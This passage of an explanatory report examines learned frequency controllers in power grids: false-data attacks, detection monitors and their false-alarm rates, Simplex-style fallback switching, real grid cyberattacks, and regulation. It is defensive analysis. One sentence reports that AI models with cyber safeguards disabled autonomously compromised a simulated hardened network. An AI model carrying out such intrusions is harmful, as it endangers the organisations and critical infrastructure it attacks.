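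Other designs combine estimation with a learned frequency controller. In *Load frequency control based on reinforcement learning for microgrids*, an unknown input observer estimates false data in both commands and measurements, as well as changes in load and generation. A DDPG controller then uses the attack estimates to correct the frequency. The abstract reports that this worked across various simulated scenarios but gives no figures.

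*Smart Frequency Control of Cyber-Physical Power System Under False Data Injection Attacks* (2024) uses an estimator, a residual test and an observer to correct the measurements and commands of a two-area system. It adds a separate controller, with coefficients tuned by a reinforcement learning agent, to reduce any remaining error. This controller is always active, so it does not have to wait for an alarm.

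Fahim and colleagues use an autoencoder to detect attacks and trigger the switch from measured to forecast demand. It uses the layout of the Iberian grid and the active and reactive power at all 486 buses, so it can check whether values at neighbouring buses are consistent. The headline detection rate of over 92 per cent matches the average for attacks on the most vulnerable buses when 5 per cent of the data were false. With 10 per cent false, the average falls to about 91 per cent. Attacks that raised some readings and lowered others were the hardest to detect.

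A forecast is a safe replacement only while demand is as expected. If a false alarm coincides with an unexpected jump in demand, the monitor replaces the data showing the jump when the controller most needs it.

Shereen and colleagues note that most work on detection and resilient control in microgrids assumes conventional distributed controllers, and might not suit learned ones. A test that checks only the readings should work with either. But an observer's estimate usually has different delays and noise from a direct measurement, and a learned controller may respond badly to inputs unlike its training data. Engineers would therefore need to train, or at least test, the controller on the observer's estimates as well as on ordinary readings.

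### How often would a monitor raise a false alarm?

A detector that is right 99 per cent of the time can still be impractical, because it makes so many decisions. Suppose that it checks the grid in ten-second windows and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the normal ones. A day has 86,400/10 = 8,640 windows, so the operator would receive

0.01 × 8,640 ≈ 86 false alarms a day,

or one about every 17 minutes. If a real attack happened once a year and lasted ten minutes, it would fill 60 windows. Even a detector that flagged all 60 would also raise more than 31,000 false alarms that year, so about one alarm in 500 would be genuine.

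Published tests are too small to rule out such a false-alarm rate. Mohamed and Kundur's detector raised no false alarms on the 318 normal records in its test. But a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of normal records would have a 4 per cent chance of passing that test, and one that wrongly flags 0.5 per cent would have a 20 per cent chance. The normal records were also simulated, with demand that varied at random. A real grid has power station failures, storms and sensor faults, which can look like attacks.

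Fahim and colleagues report false-alarm rates between 5.9 and 23.5 per cent. On ten-second windows, that would mean roughly 500 to 2,000 false alarms a day. The rate varies with the attack they tested, which is odd because false alarms occur on clean data. They may have adjusted the detector or changed the clean data for each attack. An operator could not adjust the detector this way without knowing which attack to expect.

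To limit false alarms to one a month, a detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.0004 per cent. Demonstrating a rate that low with 95 per cent confidence would take about 90 days of normal operation without an alarm.

The operator could instead wait for three alarms in a row before handing over. If errors in different windows were independent, a detector with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce three false alarms in a row about once every four months. In practice, one storm could disturb several windows, so this would happen more often. Waiting for three alarms also takes 30 seconds, and in the earlier wrong-sign example the frequency reached the relays' threshold sooner than that.

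A threshold that changes with conditions may offer a better compromise. *Prescribed-Time Mitigation of False Data Attacks in Microgrid Load Frequency Control* proposes one for an unknown input observer, to make the detector more sensitive while reducing false alarms. Raising the threshold during a disturbance would avoid many false alarms, but larger errors would go undetected when the grid has the least margin.

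Given these numbers, a full handover at every alarm is hard to justify. An operator could let the monitor replace a single reading automatically, because an unnecessary replacement does little harm if the estimate is good. Disconnecting a generator or an area on one alarm would be much riskier. Partly for this reason, Mohamed and Kundur designed their detector to separate dangerous events from harmless ones.

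### Switching when a command is unsafe

A monitor can check whether the controller's next command is safe instead of trying to recognise attacks. The Simplex architecture, an established design for safety-critical systems, pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler one that engineers have proved safe. A decision module chooses between them. In the traditional design, the simpler controller stays in control permanently after a switch. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to retrain a neural network while the simpler controller runs, and then return control to the network.

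*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) applied this to the voltage of a solar inverter, which had to stay within 3 per cent of 480 volts. The neural controller, trained with DDPG, brought the voltage close to its target about 30 per cent faster than its fallback, a droop controller.

The decision module uses a barrier certificate, a function h of the microgrid's state. If h is positive, the fallback can take over and keep the voltage within its limits. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the module predicts the value of h after one more step under the neural controller's proposed command. Let ĥ be that prediction and λ the largest error it could have. The module switches to the fallback if

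ĥ − λ ≤ 0,

or if any variable is close enough to the edge of its permitted range to cross it within one step. The fallback therefore takes over while it can still keep the voltage safe.

To test the timing, the researchers used a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage. The module switched about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have passed its limit. It never switched in 300 ordinary ten-second runs under the neural controller.

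They then searched for false inputs that would make the neural controller issue an unsafe command. From 100,000 starting states in each of three microgrid configurations, the search found 8, 6 and 5 such cases. All 19 led to a voltage violation when the neural controller acted alone, and none did when the module could switch. The small number may partly reflect a weak search, but the safety proof does not depend on how many such cases an attacker can find.

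The proof assumes that the decision module knows the microgrid's true state and has an accurate model of it. The proof would not apply if the same false readings reached the neural controller, the module and the fallback. Damare and colleagues leave noise and other uncertainty to future work. They expect the method to extend to the frequency controller of a diesel generator, but did not test this.

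Speed would also be a problem for a monitor in a distant control centre. With the wrong-sign response from the earlier examples, a deviation grows by about half in four seconds if M is 10 seconds, but more than sevenfold if M is 2 seconds. A monitor that received data every few seconds might act in time on a large grid. On a small microgrid, the monitor would have to run next to the equipment.

### How a handover can disturb the grid

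Switching controllers can cause a sudden change in generation. Suppose a learned controller has raised the generators' setpoint by 0.1 pu to cover a lasting increase in demand. If the fallback is an integral controller whose stored value starts at zero, the setpoint drops by 0.1 pu at handover. This has the same effect as a sudden 0.1 pu increase in load, so the frequency would fall and settle near 59.71 Hz until the fallback had raised the setpoint again.

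Engineers avoid a jump in the command at handover by making the inactive controller follow the active one's command, so that it starts from the same value. But after an attack that value may be wrong, so the fallback controller has to start from the last command that passed the monitor's checks and move gradually to its own.

Repeated switching can be worse than a single handover, because two controllers that are each stable can produce growing oscillations if control passes between them at the wrong moments. With 86 false alarms a day, a monitor that switched on every alarm would change controllers 172 times a day, counting the switches back.

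Damare and colleagues limit this with a stricter rule for switching back. The neural controller regains control only when

h ≥ mη|dh/dt|,

where η is the length of a step. At its current rate of change, h would then take at least m steps to reach zero. A second condition keeps every variable well inside its permitted range. With m between 2 and 4, the fallback stayed in charge for an average of 7 to 19 steps, at most about 60 milliseconds. This rule reduces rapid switching but does not guarantee a minimum time between switches. The turbines in a frequency controller respond much more slowly than an inverter, so the fallback would need to stay in charge for far longer.

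The researchers also retrained the neural controller while the fallback was active. With m at 3 or 4, none of the 19 false inputs caused a violation after the retraining. On a real grid, this retraining would expose the controller to poisoning.

### What does a fallback controller need?

A fallback controller needs measurements that the attacker has not falsified. The German fault of 2019 shows why replacing the controller is not enough. The controller there was already conventional, but according to ENTSO-E, frozen readings caused an error of up to 1,000 MW in Germany's calculated imbalance. The Austrian controller at the other end of the same lines was unaffected because it used measurements from a different source. European operators have since adopted checks based on physics as well as on duplicate data. For example, the flows on all the lines that meet at a substation must add up to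 zero, so a false reading on one line creates a mismatch.

The governors already provide one independent fallback, because they respond to the speed of their own generators. An operator could freeze the generators' setpoints and rely on droop control while investigating an alarm. In the worked example, a 0.01 pu change in demand would then shift the frequency by only about 0.03 Hz. The frequency would stay slightly off its planned value, and a large change in demand would use up reserves that secondary control normally restores. This fallback would not help if the attacker had altered the droop settings.

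Engineers also have to check that the fallback suits the grid's condition at the time of the handover. As the earlier stability limits showed, a droop setting that is safe on a large grid can be unstable in a low-inertia microgrid. Tests should include handovers just after a power station fails, with delayed communications, in response to false alarms, and in quick succession, as well as the return to the learned controller.

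Limits on the learned controller's commands give the monitor time to confirm an attack. Suppose the controller can change the total setpoint by at most 0.02 pu per minute. If the monitor needs 30 seconds to confirm an attack, the setpoint can move by only 0.01 pu in the wrong direction, and the governors would hold the resulting frequency error to about 0.03 Hz. The limit also slows recovery, so a load step of 0.1 pu would take five minutes to correct. That is acceptable for secondary control on a large grid, which normally acts over one to ten minutes. In a microgrid that relies on its learned controller for a fast response, engineers would have to limit the size of each command instead of how quickly it can change.

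## How close are these risks to real grids?

A search of public documents up to early December 2026 found no grid, pilot project or working microgrid in which a learned controller sets frequency commands, so there is no known installation to attack. Some may still exist, since companies rarely publish details of their control software and the owner of a small private microgrid has little reason to announce one.

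### What grid operators use AI for

The closest documented case concerns voltage. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (2020) describes a prototype in State Grid's control centre in Jiangsu, eastern China. Its agents regulate voltages and reduce transmission losses without overloading lines. They work with the centre's energy management system every five minutes, whereas AGC typically receives data every two to six seconds. The agents also retrain periodically, which would give an attacker a chance to poison their training data. The abstract reports numerical studies on snapshots of the real grid and does not establish that commands reached equipment without an operator's approval.

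Utilities are also studying learned frequency control. Zhang, Wu and colleagues, most of whom work for State Grid's Beijing company, propose a learned AGC controller in *Safe dynamic optimization of automatic generation control via imitation-based reinforcement learning* (2024). They tested it in simulation on the 39-bus system. The federated microgrid project mentioned earlier went further and moved its learned controls to a physical test bed, though the test bed serves no customers.

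Most other uses of AI in control rooms are forecasting and advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, covers machine learning for more accurate forecasts and for real-time recommendations to operators. PJM, which runs the largest grid in the eastern United States, wrote about its own trials in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It said the technology's potential will take time to realise and identified five needs that have to be met first. A working group of CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, spent more than two years on machine learning in grid operation, hoping to ease problems such as data overload and the mental load on operators.

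A wrong forecast does less direct harm than a wrong frequency command. If a demand forecast is 500 MW too low, operators schedule too little generation and the frequency falls, but AGC still receives the true frequency and calls up reserves. When the frequency controller itself is wrong, the grid loses that correction.

### Where simulations make the danger look too large

Many attack studies use microgrids or small test networks, where one controller can command much of the generation. On a large grid it commands far less. If the effect of a loss grows in proportion to its size, NERC's figures of 0.05 Hz per 1,000 MW in the Eastern Interconnection and 0.15 Hz in Texas mean that reaching the thresholds at which relays cut off customers would take a shortfall of about

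1,000 × 0.5/0.05 = 10,000 MW

in the Eastern Interconnection, and about 4,700 MW in Texas, where the threshold is 0.7 Hz below normal.

A secondary controller can usually move only the generators that take part in AGC, and only within the reserve they have set aside. If a controller in Texas could raise or lower generation by 500 MW, driving it from one extreme to the other would change generation by 1,000 MW and shift the frequency by about 0.15 Hz, less than a quarter of the way to the threshold. In the German fault of 2019, an error of up to 1,000 MW lowered Europe's frequency by only 0.03 Hz on average. The Texas estimate ignores oscillations, which can trip rate-of-change relays without a large shortfall.

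This protection largely disappears in a microgrid with two diesel generators, because the same controller may command both. Alarming results are therefore more realistic for microgrids than for a continental grid.

Simulated attackers also tend to know more than real ones would. Some can see the grid's full state or know the controller's parameters. The simulated operator often has no second measurement to check a false one against, whereas real control centres compare sources and reject implausible values. These checks work only if the sources are independent, which they were not in the German fault.

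Human operators are another safeguard that most simulations leave out. They can help against a slow drift over many minutes by freezing setpoints or telephoning a power station, but they cannot react in time when a deviation reaches the relays' threshold in 23 seconds, as in the earlier wrong-sign example. Leaving operators out therefore exaggerates the danger from slow attacks but makes little difference for fast ones.

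### Where simulations make it look too small

Relays can stop a failure or make it worse, so a simulation that omits them, such as that of Mohamed and colleagues, can overstate or understate the risk.

Simple linear models also leave out limits on how fast generators can change their output. Take a conventional integral loop in the isolated area from earlier, with β = 21 and a gain of 0.05 per second. After a load step of 0.1 pu, the linear model predicts a smooth recovery in which the remaining gap shrinks by almost two-thirds every 20 seconds. Now suppose that the generators can follow a new setpoint by at most 0.05 pu per minute. They need two minutes to supply the missing 0.1 pu, and the gap averages 0.05 pu over that time. The command has meanwhile grown to

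0.05 × 0.05 × 120 = 0.3 pu,

three times what the area needs. Generation therefore keeps rising for another 80 seconds and peaks at about 0.167 pu. That surplus of 0.067 pu would hold the frequency about 0.19 Hz above 60 Hz.

Engineers call this problem windup, and in conventional controllers they stop the integral from growing while the equipment is at its limit. A learned controller could learn a similar rule, but only if the simulator it trained in included the limit. Otherwise its commands would be too aggressive for the real generators even with accurate readings, and a false reading would add to the overshoot.

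The attacks in many tests are also too gentle. Some tests use random errors instead of deliberate ones, and most studies falsify readings while the rest of the grid works normally. A real attacker could wait for a storm or a power station failure, when reserves are already in use, or cut communications at the same time.

Published results are therefore likely to overstate what one compromised controller could do to a large interconnection. For a low-inertia microgrid that depends on a learned controller, they could overstate or understate the effect.

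### What have real attacks on electricity systems shown?

The best-known attacks took place in Ukraine. According to a US government alert, intrusions at three regional distribution companies in December 2015 cut power to about 225,000 customers. The attackers opened circuit breakers remotely. In December 2016, an attack on a transmission substation cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. In 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a campaign that included both attacks. In both cases the attackers disconnected equipment directly, so they did not need to deceive a frequency controller.

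The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, Poland's national cybersecurity team, describes a coordinated cyberattack on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures. The targets were more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. The attackers damaged devices at the substations that connect the farms to the grid. Distribution operators could no longer communicate with the farms or control them remotely, but the farms kept generating power. At the heat and power plant, security software blocked the attackers' destructive program.

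The attackers had enough access to disrupt generation at the farms. But CERT Polska reports that losing the output of all 30 would not have affected the stability of the Polish grid at the time. This supports the calculation for large grids, where many small sites have to fail together before the frequency changes much.

The attackers also stopped some generation, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). A parallel attack shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system at a smaller heat and power plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 residents. Staff restored operation quickly and the heat supply continued. The investigation took more than three months and uncovered a route into the plant that the team believes nobody had seen in a real attack before. A controller that learns on the grid could take in a lot of false data during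 an investigation that long.

CERT Polska found suspicious activity at the large Polish plant as early as March 2025, focused particularly on industrial automation, but could not fully confirm that the same group was responsible in both spring and December. Several of the simulated attacks require a rough model of the site, and an intruder with months of access could collect the data to build one.

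None of these accounts mentions a learned frequency controller, so none is evidence of an attack on one. They show that attackers can reach equipment that measures and controls power, and that they have so far used this access to switch equipment off or destroy it. Someone who can already open breakers gains little from false readings, unless they want to stay hidden or affect generators they can't reach directly. A loss of communications, as happened in Poland, may be a more immediate concern for a learned controller than false readings. Most attack studies change the data's values but keep it flowing, so they do not show what a controller would do if measurements from 30 sites disappeared at once.

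AI agents could make it easier to gain access. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models with their cyber safeguards disabled compromised a hardened simulated company network without human help in every completed run.

### Would the EU AI Act cover a learned frequency controller?

The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components used in managing and operating the electricity supply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

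Whether a frequency controller is a safety component depends on how regulators read the term. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the European Commission's draft guidelines, explains that a safety component must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. Controlling or limiting possible harm counts, but optimising performance or cost does not. Load frequency control arguably does both, because it keeps frequency away from dangerous values and divides the work among generators.

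None of the electricity examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page is a frequency controller. A system that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes is outside the high-risk category because it lacks the direct link to potential harm that a frequency controller has. The nearest analogy may be a system that monitors road traffic and adjusts traffic lights, which the Commission counts as high-risk. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a trade article, also places AI for load distribution and grid stability in the category. A learned frequency controller on a public grid would therefore probably be high-risk, though the draft does not settle the matter.

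The attack monitor beside the controller might not be covered. The European Commission includes a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about grid stability, but excludes such a system if a human operator checks the anomalies it flags. It also excludes systems used only for cybersecurity. Two monitors with similar software could therefore be classified differently.

The high-risk category also requires the organisation using the system to be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive, according to McCann FitzGerald. This could exempt many of the most exposed sites, since a factory or campus that runs its own microgrid may not be one. Systems in use before 2 December 2027 are also exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. If a controller keeps learning, it may be unclear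 when retraining counts as a significant design change.

For a high-risk controller, Article 15 of the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Article 9 requires testing against metrics defined in advance, and Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system and interrupt it. A person could not approve every command when the controller issues one every few seconds, so in practice oversight would mean monitoring the controller and being able to switch to a fallback.

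The Act does not explicitly require adversarial testing of high-risk systems. A provider would find it hard to show resistance to manipulated inputs without such testing, but the Act does not specify the attacker, the perturbation bound or the acceptable frequency deviation. Technical standards are supposed to supply this kind of detail. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

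### Electricity rules and official guidance

The EU's network code on cybersecurity for electricity, adopted in 2024, applies to organisations whose failure could disrupt cross-border power flows. They must assess their cyber risks, apply security controls and report serious attacks, and the most important ones must hold regular exercises. An operator with a learned controller would have to include it in the risk assessment if it supported a critical process. An exercise could include sending false data to the controller, but the code does not require any adversarial testing of learned controllers.

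In North America, NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection standards similarly require operators of important control centres to restrict access, manage software changes and assess vulnerabilities at least every 15 months. Tests before a software change check that it will not weaken the required security protections, but not whether plausible false readings would lead to a harmful command.

NERC's balancing standard, BAL-001, sets requirements for an area's performance but not for how a controller computes its commands. It prohibits an area's ACE from staying beyond a frequency-dependent limit for more than 30 consecutive minutes. A learned controller could comply for years under ordinary conditions and still have a weakness that only a deliberate attack would expose. NERC's standards apply to the bulk power system, which generally excludes small local microgrids.

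The most direct guidance on AI in industrial control is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it with partner agencies in the United States and six other countries, including Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computers and devices that run physical equipment. CISA warns that models of a physical process can drift over time and that AI can lead to the bypassing of safety processes. Both warnings apply to frequency control. A controller trained on a grid with plenty of inertia may become too aggressive as rotating generators close, and an operator who trusts it may loosen the limits on its commands. The guidance is voluntary, so it cannot oblige an operator to test a controller against an attacker before connecting it to a grid.
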